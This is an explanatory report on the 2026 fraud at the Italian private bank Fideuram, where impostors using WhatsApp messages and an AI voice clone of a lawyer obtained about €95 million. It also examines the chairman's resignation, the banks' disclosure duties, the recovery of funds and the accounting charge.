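# What followed inside Fideuram after the €95 million AI voice-clone fraud of 2026

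## What happened at Fideuram in February 2026?

In February 2026 fraudsters tricked Fideuram, an Italian private bank, into sending about €95 million to accounts abroad. They posed as the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, the bank's owner, and backed up the request with a phone call that used an AI clone of the voice of a lawyer Fideuram's chairman knew. The transfers ran from 23 to 25 February, but the public learned of them only on 25 September, when the Milan daily Corriere della Sera published the story.

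Most accounts go back to Corriere's reconstruction, which other Italian outlets retold the same day. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) is the fullest retelling. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) and Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) give much the same account. All four credit Corriere, so their agreement adds little confirmation. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) adds more because the agency had two unnamed sources of its own, who described the same sequence and much the same sums, though they may also have talked to Corriere. Intesa Sanpaolo and Fideuram declined to comment to Reuters.

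A more exact account appeared a few days later in a less reliable source. Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, describes a seizure decree of the Court of Milan and gives the dates, amounts and recipients of the transfers. The article ran on The Vermilion, a general-interest website, and reads like a translation from Italian, at one point calling the impostor "the false Ad", after the Italian abbreviation for a chief executive. Its figures fit the rounded ones reported elsewhere. Williams gives €95.18 million where Reuters gives €95 million, and the €42.565 million that Williams says went to Hong Kong matches the "more than 40 million" that, according to il Giornale, a bank in China blocked. The details are probably sound, but they depend on a second-hand reading of a court document.

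### The bank and the people

Fideuram, in full Fideuram – Intesa Sanpaolo Private Banking, manages money for wealthy clients. It is Italy's leading private bank and manages about €450 billion, according to Forbes Italia. It belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, the country's largest bank, but has its own chairman and treasury. The €95 million left through the treasury, the department that manages and moves the bank's own money.

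The chairman was Paolo Molesini, a veteran of the group. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) includes a photograph from October 2004 of Molesini presenting a new bank for wealthy customers. He was then head of private banking at Banca Intesa, one of the banks that later merged into Intesa Sanpaolo. More than twenty years later, a message from the parent company's leadership would not have seemed strange to him.

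The fraudsters used the name of Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, who wrote none of the messages. They also impersonated the managing partner in Italy of the international law firm A&O Shearman, who knew Molesini personally and was unaware of the fraud. Fideuram's finance director, who also ran treasury, carried out the payments on the chairman's instruction.

### The deception, step by step

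On Monday 23 February Molesini received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Messina. According to il Giornale's retelling of Corriere's report, the sender wrote urgently that Intesa risked missing a financial operation abroad, that a few transfers would secure it, and that for technical reasons they had to go through Fideuram's treasury. Williams, following the decree, gives a fuller pretext, in which the false Messina described the purchase of an international bank and wanted Fideuram to make the payments so that a leak would not wreck the deal. The two excuses differ, but one message could have contained both, and either would explain why Italy's largest bank needed a subsidiary to pay on its behalf.

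The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina. According to Williams, the chairman knew this, but the familiar tone of the messages and the references in them outweighed it.

Molesini then took a call from someone who sounded like the A&O Shearman partner, confirmed the instruction and offered to act as intermediary. Molesini recognised the voice, but it was a voice clone, meaning synthetic speech that an AI model produces to sound like a particular person. Both Corriere and Reuters' sources describe it that way, although neither Reuters nor il Giornale explains how anyone established afterwards that the voice was synthetic. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*, an English-language retelling of the Reuters story, says there was no human behind the call. Reuters' sources said only that callers used AI to replicate the voice, so a person may have been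 doing the talking.

Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then named the foreign companies and gave the details of the accounts to pay. The false lawyer also asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement, Williams reports, and sent a power of attorney (a document that authorises one person to act for another) with what looked like the signatures of Intesa's top management. There were also eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper.

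The fraudsters had also prepared the finance director, who would have to move the money. According to the decree, someone posing as the chief executive sent the director a WhatsApp message saying that Molesini would soon be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers. Williams leaves it unclear whether the impostor used Messina's name again or that of Fideuram's own chief executive. Molesini then got in touch, and the finance director arranged the payments.

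The first transfer, made the same Monday, sent €4.98 million to a Portuguese company called Vertentarticulada at Portugal's Banco BPI. Six more went to other Portuguese companies on Tuesday. On Wednesday 25 February, four payments totalling €42.565 million reached the account of a company, Goldspring, at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. Williams gives no separate total for Tuesday, but subtracting the Monday and Wednesday payments from the whole sum leaves about €47.6 million, or half of it.

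The press accounts differ from these figures on when the money left and where it went. Forbes Italia reports that it all left within a few hours, whereas the decree spreads the transfers over three days, which affects how much time anyone at the bank had to stop the later payments. Reuters and the outlets repeating Corriere's story also report that the transfers went mainly to China and Hong Kong. According to the decree, about €52.6 million, or 55 per cent, went first to Portuguese companies. The press may have been describing where the money went next; if not, the court document is the more reliable source.

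On the Wednesday Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and the bank began trying to get the money back.

### Why the request seemed plausible

Il Post classes the case as a CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a senior executive to obtain a payment. The criminals use a believable story to get the victim to make the transfer willingly (social engineering) and disguise the origin of their calls and messages (spoofing), so they don't need to break into a computer system. The target is usually an employee who hesitates to question the boss. At Fideuram the target was the bank's chairman, so the fraudsters posed as Messina, who ranked above the chairman in the group.

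The story suited that structure. A parent may have reasons to route a deal through a company it owns, and executives do keep acquisitions secret. Il Post adds that a total near €100 million was normal for an operation of this kind and well within the reach of a bank that manages €450 billion. The second point is weaker than the first, because Fideuram manages the €450 billion for clients, while the payments came out of the treasury. The €450 billion is therefore weak evidence of what the bank could comfortably send abroad in three days, though it does suggest that the people involved were used to large sums.

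Secrecy also helped the fraudsters. A chairman who believes that a leak would destroy an acquisition has a reason not to ask colleagues about a doubtful request, and the confidentiality agreement made keeping quiet something like a duty. Haste also made consultation less likely, since the first payment left on the day of the first message.

Molesini received a call in the voice of a known lawyer, emails that matched the call, and a power of attorney that matched the message from the false Messina. All of these came from the fraudsters, so the later ones added nothing to the first, though someone receiving them might well feel that several independent parties had vouched for the deal. A call to Messina on the number Molesini already had would have provided independent evidence, because the fraudsters did not control that line.

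If the decree's account is right, the finance director was in an even harder position. In a message, the false chief executive predicted that the chairman would ask for transfers, and the chairman then did. Verifying the chairman's identity would not have exposed the fraud, because the request really came from Molesini, who had already been deceived.

In the accounts published so far, the voice on the call is the only element made with AI. The false Messina communicated in writing, and none of the press reports describes a clone of Messina's voice. Forged emails and letterheads are much older tools. Still, the call may have had a disproportionate effect, because most people accept a familiar voice as proof of identity, and the call came after a message from an unfamiliar number. The reporting doesn't make clear whether Molesini would have gone ahead without it.

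Earlier frauds followed the same pattern. Il Post recalls an employee in Hong Kong who in 2024 grew suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, then joined a video conference in which a fake version of the finance chief confirmed it. That fraud cost $25 million. In Italy, il Giornale lists losses of €5.5 million at the gambling company Sisal and €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont. Reuters notes that in 2025 fraudsters used AI to mimic an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which the authorities later recovered. According to il Giornale, the pretext was a ransom for two hostages who did not exist. Fideuram was therefore not the first case of voice cloning, although il Giornale considers its use there a leap beyond the Sisal and Maire Tecnimont frauds. The Fideuram fraud involved a larger sum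 than any of these cases, and its victim was a bank.

### Timeline

The dates and amounts for February come from Williams's account of the decree.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Molesini receives the false message from "Messina". Fideuram sends €4.98 million to a company in Portugal. |
| 24 February | Fideuram makes six more transfers to Portuguese companies. |
| 25 February | Fideuram sends €42.565 million to Hong Kong in four payments. Banco BPI warns the bank. |
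| 12 March | Molesini resigns as chairman, citing personal reasons. |
| May | A Milan judge signs the seizure decree, which freezes about €13 million at a bank in Portugal. |
| 25 September | Corriere della Sera publishes the story. Reuters follows with its own sources. |
| 26 September | il Giornale reports that Milan prosecutors are also investigating frauds on two other banks, with no link so far to Fideuram. |
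| 28 September | TechSpot describes Molesini as an executive who "lost his high-paying position" because of the scam. |
| 30 September | Williams publishes details from the seizure decree. |

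## Was an executive dismissed?

No published account shows that Fideuram dismissed anyone over the fraud. Paolo Molesini, the chairman who gave the payment instructions, resigned on 12 March 2026, fifteen days after the last transfer. According to il Giornale, the official statement cited "ragioni personali" (personal reasons). Reuters reports the same reason and adds that Fideuram gave no further explanation at the time.

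In March the public could not connect the resignation with the fraud, because Corriere della Sera did not reveal the fraud until September. Fideuram knew about the fraud and had spent two weeks trying to recover the money by the time the chairman left.

### Molesini's career and other posts

Molesini had led Fideuram for about eleven years. He was chief executive and general manager from 2015 to 2020 and became chairman in February 2020, according to FIRSTonline's undated article *Paolo Molesini appointed chairman of Intesa San Paolo Private Banking*. Ca' Foscari Alumni's *Paolo Molesini*, a profile by his Venice university's alumni association, describes his earlier career. He worked as a strategy consultant in London, Rome and Barcelona, rose to managing director of the insurer Sanpaolo Vita, and was a retail manager at the bank Monte Paschi from 2001 to 2003. He ran an Intesa company from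 2004 until he moved to Fideuram.

In April 2024 Intesa Sanpaolo confirmed Molesini as chairman and announced Lino Mainolfi as Fideuram's chief executive and general manager (Intesa Sanpaolo, 2024). Italian company law limits a director's mandate to three financial years. If the 2024 confirmation opened a new mandate, it could have lasted until shareholders approved the 2026 accounts in the spring of 2027. In that case Molesini resigned about a year before his term ended.

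FIRSTonline lists Molesini as chairman of two other companies in the group, Sanpaolo Invest and Intesa Sanpaolo Private Banking, which is separate from Fideuram despite the similar name. Outside the group, he chaired the Querini Stampalia Foundation, a cultural institution in Venice, and Assoreti, the trade association of Italian firms that sell investments through networks of advisers. He may have given up some of these posts before 2026. Reuters and il Giornale mention only the Fideuram chairmanship when they report his departure, so it is unclear whether he kept any of the others. If he kept a seat elsewhere in the group after 12 March, he had probably not lost the parent's confidence.

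Neither Reuters nor il Giornale reports what Molesini earned, whether he received a payment on leaving, or who succeeded him.

Five weeks later, Intesa reorganised the division that includes Fideuram. On 15 April Intesa Sanpaolo (2026) announced two new coordination units in wealth management, one for digital transformation under Luca Bortolan and one for strategic projects, chiefly expansion abroad, under Gianluca La Calce. The company tied the change to a business plan it had presented in February. It did not mention the fraud, Molesini or a new chairman, and neither unit has a stated role in treasury or payments. There is no good reason to treat the reorganisation as a response to the fraud.

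### Where the claim of a lost job comes from

The claim that an executive lost his job over the fraud goes back to a story TechSpot published on 28 September, three days after Reuters reported the fraud. An introductory note above the story says that "high profile executives are losing their jobs as a consequence" of AI-assisted deception. The opening sentence describes "yet another case" of an executive who "lost his high-paying position due to an AI-based scam". The article names no earlier case and gives no figure for the pay.

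Further down, TechSpot's article is more cautious. It says that Molesini resigned soon after the fraud began, and later that he resigned in March without a specific explanation and that the fraud "might explain" his departure. The opening states that explanation as fact. It is also the page's description, which search engines and social networks often show beside a link, so some readers will have seen only the stronger version.

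TechSpot attributes its opening claim to "sources familiar with the matter", the same phrase Reuters uses for its two informants. TechSpot links to the Reuters story and identifies no informants of its own. But Reuters cites those two people on the deception, the money and the criminal inquiry, not on why the resignation happened. It reports the resignation separately, with the reason Molesini gave. The causal claim therefore seems to be TechSpot's own inference.

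TechSpot doesn't explicitly claim a dismissal either. The phrase "lost his position due to a scam" could loosely describe a resignation, but most readers will take it to mean he was removed, and nothing in the article supports that.

Two days after TechSpot's article, Williams wrote that "the poor president had to resign". This is closer to a claim that he was forced out, but it is weak evidence. Williams cites no source for the resignation, not even the seizure decree, and a judge ordering a seizure would have had little reason to discuss why a chairman left. The article is also probably a translation, so "had to" may mean only that Molesini felt obliged to go.

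### Why Molesini left

Molesini may have left for reasons unrelated to the fraud. That is the plain meaning of the official reason, and his age makes it believable. The Ca' Foscari profile gives his age as 60 when he was already chairman of Fideuram, a post he took up in 2020, and FIRSTonline reports that he was working in London by 1986. He was probably in his mid-sixties by March 2026, and he had been with the group for more than twenty years. Illness, a family matter or a retirement planned before February would all fit the statement, but no one has reported any of them.

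The date of Molesini's resignation is hard to explain if it was unrelated to the fraud. He had been chairman for a little over six years, or about 2,200 days. If an unrelated departure had been equally likely on any of those days, the chance of it falling within the fifteen days after the last transfer would have been less than 1 per cent. The real figure is somewhat higher, because Italian companies often change directors in the spring, when shareholders approve the accounts. Even so, an unrelated resignation would be quite a coincidence, and a chairman who has just ordered €95 million to be sent to criminals has an obvious reason to leave quickly.

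The fraud therefore probably played some part in the resignation. It is much harder to tell whether Molesini made the decision alone.

Molesini may have resigned by choice. He had personally passed on the false request, and a chairman in that position might well resign out of embarrassment or a sense of responsibility without being asked. The little that is known about the aftermath is consistent with this. Il Giornale reports that, as far as is known, the bank has taken no action against Molesini, and he is not a suspect in the criminal case. There is no statement from Molesini about his reasons.

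Intesa may also have asked him to resign, or hinted that he should. As Fideuram's owner, it had the decisive say over who chaired the bank, and the fraudsters had used the name of Intesa's own chief executive. A negotiated resignation would have spared both sides a public removal, which would have been hard to explain without disclosing the fraud. Fideuram had strong reason to avoid that disclosure because a private bank depends on its clients' trust.

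But this shows only that Intesa had the means and a motive to force an executive out. No outlet has reported a request to resign, a threat of removal or a board meeting about it, even from an unnamed source. Reuters' sources knew a good deal about the case, and Reuters would probably have reported a forced exit if they had described one. They may not have known of one, or may have preferred not to discuss it.

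The absence of action against Molesini doesn't show whether he was forced out. The bank may have seen its chairman as a victim, or it may have pressed him to leave and agreed not to pursue him. Il Giornale also qualifies its report with "a quanto risulta" (as far as is known) and doesn't specify whether it means a lawsuit, an internal proceeding or both. The phrase "personal reasons" doesn't help much either, since companies use it for departures of every kind. Neither Molesini nor the two banks, which declined to comment, are known to have linked the resignation to the fraud.

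### The finance director and other staff

The finance director's job was the other one at Fideuram most obviously at risk. Neither Reuters nor il Giornale reports a dismissal, suspension, transfer or disciplinary proceeding, or says whether the director is still in the post. Reuters' sources said no Fideuram executive was under investigation, but that concerns the criminal case, not employment.

The lack of news about a dismissal is weaker evidence for a finance director than it would be for a chairman. Fideuram issued a statement when Molesini left, but a finance director can change jobs inside a large banking group without the press noticing. Newspapers did not report the fraud itself for seven months.

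Neither outlet mentions Mainolfi, the chief executive appointed in 2024, or reports consequences for anyone else at the bank. Molesini's resignation is the only departure from Fideuram that the press has linked to the fraud.

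## What have the bank and its chairman said in public?

No outlet has reported a public statement about the fraud from Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo or Molesini. The two banks declined to comment to Reuters on 25 September, the day the story broke. Reuters does not mention approaching Molesini or A&O Shearman, the impersonated lawyer's firm. By early December, no comment had been reported from A&O Shearman, Molesini's successor or Fideuram's chief executive, Lino Mainolfi. New reporting on the fraud seems to have stopped at the end of September, so journalists may have stopped asking. The March resignation notice is still the only known official explanation of the chairman's exit.

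Some newspaper reports nevertheless favour the bank. According to Reuters, Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Il Giornale, retelling Corriere, credits the bank's internal controls with raising the alarm. In Williams's account of the seizure decree, however, the recovery effort starts with a warning from the Portuguese bank BPI. Fideuram has not confirmed either version on the record.

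### What the chief executives talked about

Both chief executives spoke in public between the fraud and Corriere's story, and neither mentioned the fraud. On 29 July Intesa Sanpaolo (2026) published comments by Messina, whose name the impostor had used five months earlier. He called the first half of the year "the best six-month performance in our history", praised the group's "technology leadership" and thanked its staff for their "professionalism, dedication and extraordinary contribution".

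On 17 August Mainolfi commented on figures from the trade association Assoreti. A news agency report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Fideuram*, quotes him on "the trust that clients and professionals continue to place in us" and on Fideuram's aim to remain a "solid and reliable" point of reference. Clients had brought in a net €8.7 billion over the half-year without knowing about the fraud, so the figure doesn't show how they would have reacted to it. Nothing Mainolfi said was false, and a comment on results is not the usual place to announce a crime, but he was inviting confidence in the bank's reliability while its clients lacked a fact that some of them would have thought relevant.

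On 3 November, Intesa reported its first results since the story broke. Il Cittadino Online's *Intesa San Paolo* (2026) carried Messina's remarks under a headline about record figures. Teleborsa's *Intesa, Messina* (2026) led with his attack on a new bank contribution in the budget law and his complaint that no other sector in the world had "excess profits squared". Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Intesa* (2026) broke the results down by division and put nine-month private banking profit at €1.3 billion, up 4.9 per cent. Those figures run only to 30 September, five days after Corriere's story, which is too early to show whether clients left. No remarks by Messina about the fraud have surfaced from that day, though he may have been asked about it and his answer not reported.

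### Did Intesa have to tell investors?

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 requires companies with publicly traded securities to publish inside information about themselves as soon as possible. Article 7 defines inside information as precise information that is not yet public and would be likely to significantly affect the price of the company's securities if it came out. The duty to publish, in Article 17, would have fallen on Intesa, whose shares trade in Milan. Fideuram has no traded shares, but an event at a subsidiary can count as inside information about the parent if it is big enough to move the parent's share price.

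By the end of February the facts were precise and secret, so the remaining test was their likely effect on the share price. The regulation sets no threshold in euros. The test is whether a reasonable investor would be likely to use the information in deciding whether to buy or sell. Intesa earned €5.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or about €31 million a day, so the €95 million equals about three days' profit, and the €36 million still missing equals little more than one day's. The €95 million is the fairer measure because nobody knew in February how much would come back, but it is still less than 2 per cent of the half-year's profit.

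Anyone arguing that the fraud was price-sensitive therefore has to rely on what it suggested about the bank's controls. Investors might care less about the €95 million than about how a few messages and a phone call could get that much sent abroad in three days, since the next loss could be larger. They also had particular reasons to care about Intesa's management in 2026, because its new business plan relied heavily on wealth management and the group made an offer in June to the shareholders of another bank, Monte dei Paschi di Siena. The concern is reasonable, but the legal test is a significant effect on the share price, and a single fraud of this size at a bank as profitable as Intesa probably would not have one.

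In February, Article 17 allowed a company to delay publishing inside information if it met three conditions: immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay was not likely to mislead the public, and the company could keep the information secret. An amendment that took effect on 5 June 2026 replaced the second condition with a narrower one, that the withheld information must not contradict the company's latest announcement on the same matter. Trying to recover stolen money would plausibly be a legitimate interest. A company that delays must tell the market regulator (Consob in Italy) about the delay once it publishes.

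Intesa had presumably decided that the fraud was not price-sensitive, because it declined to comment when Corriere reported it in September. A company that has been allowed to delay publishing inside information must publish it as soon as possible once it leaks. Corriere's story gave names, sums and a method, so if Intesa had been holding back inside information, it would have had to issue a statement that day.

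### Did Fideuram have to tell its supervisors?

A bank that keeps an incident from the public may still have to report it to its supervisors. The main rule is Article 19 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks since January 2025. It requires banks to report major incidents affecting their information technology. Banks in a group the size of Intesa send these confidential reports to the Bank of Italy, which passes them to the European Central Bank. A bank must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

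A deception like this one probably does not count as an incident related to information and communication technology under DORA, which defines such an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems. The fraudsters used technology to commit the crime, but, as il Giornale points out, they did not need to break into any computer system at Fideuram.

However, DORA also covers payment-related incidents, "whether ICT-related or not", if they harm the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of payment data, or harm the bank's payment services. The services worked normally and the fraudsters are not reported to have stolen or altered any data, so the remaining question is whether the payment data were authentic. They seem to have been, because the orders were genuine and the bank's records show exactly what its executives meant to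 do. One could argue otherwise, since the account details came from an impostor and belonged to companies with no part in any Intesa deal, but then every payment that a customer made to a fraudster by mistake would be an incident at the customer's bank.

The incident would also have to be major. When nobody has broken into a system, the detailed rules treat an incident as major only if it affects critical services and meets at least two other criteria from a list that includes losses above €100,000. Fideuram's loss far exceeded this, but an effect on critical services would be hard to show when every system was working normally.

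Fideuram therefore probably had no clear duty to report under DORA. It may have done so anyway, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders would not know. The supervisors had other ways to find out. Banks include fraud losses in their regular operational risk reports, whatever the method, and a supervisor can ask a bank for information at any time.

### What the accounts had to show

Accounting rules require a company to explain material items in its next set of accounts, but not to announce a fraud when it happens. An item is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the people who rely on those accounts.

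Fideuram and Intesa might have had to disclose the February 2026 fraud in their accounts for 2025. The international standard IAS 10 requires a company to disclose a material event that happens after the year ends but before the board approves the accounts. The company describes the event in a note and estimates its financial effect, without changing the year's figures. Whether this applied depends on when each board approved its accounts and whether the loss was material to each company.

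The half-year accounts are a clearer case, because IAS 34, the standard for interim reports, requires companies to disclose the nature and amount of items that are unusual in nature, size or incidence. A payment of €95 million to impostors is certainly unusual. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), a summary of an article in the newspaper La Verità, reports that the bank's half-year accounts contained a provision of €38 million among charges unrelated to ordinary operations. That is less than 1 per cent of Intesa's profit for the period, so the parent could fairly treat it as immaterial, but it is harder to dismiss for the private banking division, where it is over 4 per cent of the €868 million earned.

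No newspaper seems to have linked the charge to a fraud before September. Either the accounts did not describe the cause plainly, or nobody outside the bank read them closely enough to notice.

### Silence or an earlier warning

If these readings of the law are right, no rule clearly required either bank to announce the fraud, and the seven months of silence were largely a choice. Fideuram did tell the people whose help it needed, and its lawyer, Guido Alleva, filed a criminal complaint in Milan.

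The best reason for keeping quiet was to avoid revealing to the thieves which accounts investigators had found. The judge did not sign the order freezing money in Portugal until May, and in September, according to il Giornale, investigators were still following cryptocurrency through several countries, hoping to reach it before anyone turned it into cash. But the thieves had known since the winter that Fideuram was pursuing them, because a bank in China had blocked a large part of the money. A short announcement of the fraud would have told them little if it left out how far the tracing had got.

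Secrecy rules for criminal investigations gave the bank only limited grounds for staying silent. Article 329 of Italy's code of criminal procedure protects the steps that prosecutors and police take, generally until the suspect has a right to know about them, but it does not stop a victim from disclosing that a crime occurred. A prosecutor can order a person who has given evidence not to discuss what they know, but for no more than two months. No outlet has reported such an order in this case, and one issued in March would have expired by the end of May.

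The main argument for speaking earlier is that it could have protected other potential victims. The method was easy to describe and repeat, and a bank that knew of it could have told its executives to call the parent company before paying. Messina could also have said publicly that he never orders payments over WhatsApp, which would have revealed nothing about the investigation.

It is unclear whether a warning from Fideuram would have prevented other frauds. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as further victims, but the dates of those frauds are not public, so they may have happened before Fideuram's. Fideuram was itself defrauded a year after the voice-clone fraud on the businessman Massimo Moratti was national news in Italy. A warning from one bank to others, with details of the method, might have been more effective than that news coverage, but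 that is a guess.

Fideuram could have warned other banks without issuing a press release. Article 45 of DORA allows financial firms to share information about cyber threats, including criminals' techniques, within trusted groups and under rules that protect confidential business information. A description of the February fraud with the names removed could have reached other banks within days, without alarming Fideuram's clients. It is not known whether the bank sent one. If it did, the criticism that it left other banks exposed is much weaker.

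### Supervisors and politicians

No public comment on the fraud has come to light from the Bank of Italy, the European Central Bank, Consob or the Italian parliament. The silence of the Bank of Italy and the ECB means little, because the law binds them to professional secrecy about the banks they supervise. They could have questioned Fideuram in February, or inspected its treasury since, without saying so. EU law generally requires them to publish penalties, so the public should hear if either one fines the bank. Members of parliament are not bound by secrecy, but the public quarrel between Intesa and politicians in November was about the tax burden on banks.

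The closest thing to an official response is a general warning published before the public knew of the case. UIF's *Comunicazione dell’8 giugno 2026* (2026) is a notice from Italy's financial intelligence unit, a body within the Bank of Italy that analyses reports of suspicious transactions. It describes "significant growth" in scams, computer fraud and related offences, and also covers money muling, in which people let criminals move stolen funds through their accounts. The unit based its findings on suspicious-transaction reports, inspections and its work with Italian and foreign authorities. It may well have known of the Fideuram transfers, since they were more than three months old by June and a Milan judge had already ordered a seizure, but there is no evidence that the case prompted the notice.

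## How much money came back, and who bore the loss?

A bank in China blocked a little over €40 million of the €95 million and returned it to Fideuram. The authorities froze about €13 million more in Portugal, but no outlet has reported that Fideuram has received it. The remaining €36 million to €40 million passed through more accounts abroad, and most or all of it was converted into cryptocurrency. Fideuram, and therefore its owner, Intesa Sanpaolo, bore the loss. Nothing published suggests that clients lost anything.

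### Recalls and seizures

Avico (2026) writes in *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* that the bank recovered much of the money, either by recalling it or with the help of Milan prosecutors, who seized it.

Once a payment has reached a customer of another bank, the sending bank has to ask that bank to return the money, using a message called a recall. If the money is still in the account, the receiving bank can hold it while it investigates, though it may need the account holder's consent to send it back. Under the common European rules for euro transfers, a bank can recall a fraudulent payment for up to 13 months, and the receiving bank has 15 working days to answer, but these time limits are of little use if the account is emptied on the first day.

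Hong Kong is outside that scheme, so Fideuram depended on the local bank's cooperation and on local law. A Hong Kong bank that suspects it is holding the proceeds of a crime must report it, and generally needs police consent before releasing the money. Victims often then have to sue the account holder to recover it. Il Post reports that the Chinese bank returned the €40 million immediately, so Fideuram seems to have avoided a lawsuit. The bank may have stopped the transfers before the account holder could use the money, but no one has explained how the return worked.

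In a seizure, a judge orders a bank to freeze money connected with a suspected crime. The order needs no one's consent and can reach money that has already moved to someone else's account. But it requires a criminal case and, if the money is abroad, help from that country's authorities. A seizure only freezes the money, so the victim needs a further decision to get it back.

### Why a day or two mattered

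Fideuram sent the last €42.565 million to Hong Kong on Wednesday 25 February, the same day that Banco BPI warned it about the transfers. The other €52.6 million had gone to Portuguese companies on Monday and Tuesday. If the Chinese bank returned everything it received, Fideuram recovered all of Wednesday's money, while the authorities froze only about a quarter of the money sent earlier.

A head start of a day or two probably accounted for much of the difference. The Hong Kong money was also easier to stop because it was all in one company's account, whereas the Portuguese payments went to several companies. The thieves may also have been slower to empty the Hong Kong account.

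If the court's figures, as Williams relays them, are right, almost all the missing money left through Portugal.

From there the money was harder to follow. Zazoom Social News' *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) lists accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, a Canadian money-transfer platform and two Bitcoin wallets. A thief can make each transfer online in minutes, but the bank or the prosecutors have to find the next account and then persuade or compel another institution to freeze it.

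Once the money is in bitcoin, there may be no institution to ask for its return. Nobody can recall a bitcoin payment, and whoever has the wallet's private key controls what is in it. The authorities usually have their best chance to act when the owner uses an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because an exchange can freeze a customer's account.

### How much is missing?

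Published figures for the missing money range from €36 million to €42 million. Part of the discrepancy comes from the Reuters story, which reports that Fideuram recovered roughly €53 million and that some €36 million is still missing. Those sums total about €89 million, €6 million less than the €95 million stolen.

Other outlets chose one of the two figures. Geekweek Interia's *AI okradła bank na 95 mln euro. Przestępcy sklonowali głos prezesa*, a Polish account, gives €53 million recovered and €42 million lost. Zazoom Social News' *Truffa da 95mln di € a Fideuram tramite finto Whatsapp Ai* (2026), a repost of an Italian article, gives €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. Both pairs add up to €95 million, so in each case someone probably calculated one number by subtracting the other from the total.

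A third figure for the loss, €39.5 million, lies between the other two. It appears in La Stampa and in a headline from the news agency ANSA that Zazoom reproduces. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026) gives €39 million, probably the same figure rounded down.

| Missing | Source | Accounted for, out of €95 million | Probable basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| €36 million | Reuters, il Giornale, Il Post, Sky TG24 | €59 million | Corriere's figure, perhaps covering only the money turned into cryptocurrency |
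| €39–39.5 million | La Stampa, ANSA, Il Fatto Quotidiano | €55.5–56 million | The whole sum less all the Hong Kong money and the Portuguese seizure |
| €42 million | Geekweek Interia | €53 million | The whole sum less Reuters' figure for the money recovered |

The €42 million loss figure is probably too high. Reuters' €53 million recovery figure seems to add the two amounts il Giornale reports, "more than 40 million" from China and 13 million in Portugal, but omit the "more than". If the Chinese bank returned the full €42.565 million, the recoveries total about €55.6 million. Subtracting that from the €95.18 million in the court decree leaves a loss of €39.6 million, almost exactly the figure La Stampa and ANSA give.

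That explains a little under half of the missing €6 million. The other €3.6 million is the difference between €39.6 million and the widely reported €36 million. Il Giornale and Sky TG24 both write that "at least" €36 million was converted into cryptocurrency. That figure may therefore cover only the money that investigators traced into cryptocurrency, and they may have lost track of a few million more before that point. Or the authorities may have frozen another €3 million or €4 million that the press has not described.

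Il Post's account would fit the second explanation. It reports that "tens of millions" more came back from a Portuguese bank, and its totals add up only if about €19 million came from there. But il Giornale's figure of €13 million is more precise, and "tens of millions" may be loose wording. The best estimate of the money neither returned nor frozen is therefore about €39.5 million.

### Has Fideuram received the seized money?

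Reuters and Il Post count the Portuguese money as recovered, but il Giornale says only that a judge seized it. Until Fideuram receives the money, it is still missing all of the €52.6 million it sent to Portugal.

An EU regulation of 2018 on freezing and confiscation orders, which applies in both Italy and Portugal, sets out how a victim can get frozen money back. The authorities of the country that issued the freezing order decide whether to return the money, and the country holding it carries out the decision. The money can be returned only if nobody contests the victim's right to it, the authorities do not need it as evidence, and returning it would not harm the rights of others. An account holder who claimed to have received the money honestly, or another fraud victim whose money went into the same account, could delay its return.

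Fideuram still has a good chance of getting the money back. The bank can show when it sent each payment and to whom, and there was no real acquisition to justify any of them. Il Giornale notes that prosecutors returned almost all of Massimo Moratti's money, but that was a far smaller sum, and the Fideuram money passed through more hands.

### The €38 million charge

Fideuram's half-year accounts list €38 million in charges unrelated to ordinary operations, up from zero a year earlier, according to the opening of a La Verità article republished by Zazoom.

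Zazoom's summary says the €38 million covers losses from the fraud, but La Verità quotes only the name of the line in the accounts and a reference to "growing operational risks connected with fraud", which could describe the whole banking industry. The charge is still very likely connected to the fraud, because it is unusual, it appeared in the same half-year, and its size falls between the two main estimates of the missing money.

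Neither quotation shows whether the €38 million is before or after tax. It could be after tax, because Italian banks often present unusual charges that way in their summary income statements. Knowing which it is would show how Fideuram treated the money frozen in Portugal.

If the charge is before tax, Fideuram wrote off €38 million of the €52.6 million that had not come back. It must then have expected to recover the remaining €14.6 million, which is close to the sum frozen in Portugal. That would be a confident judgment, because the international standard IAS 37 lets a company record a possible recovery as an asset only when it is virtually certain, and in June the seizure was only weeks old.

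If the charge is after tax, the numbers fit a more cautious approach, in which the bank counted none of the frozen money and would record any that came back later as a gain. Italian banks pay corporate income tax at 27.5 per cent, so writing off the full €52.6 million would cost Fideuram about €38.1 million after tax. This is a closer match than the first reading gives, but it could be a coincidence, since such a charge may rest on rough estimates or include other items.

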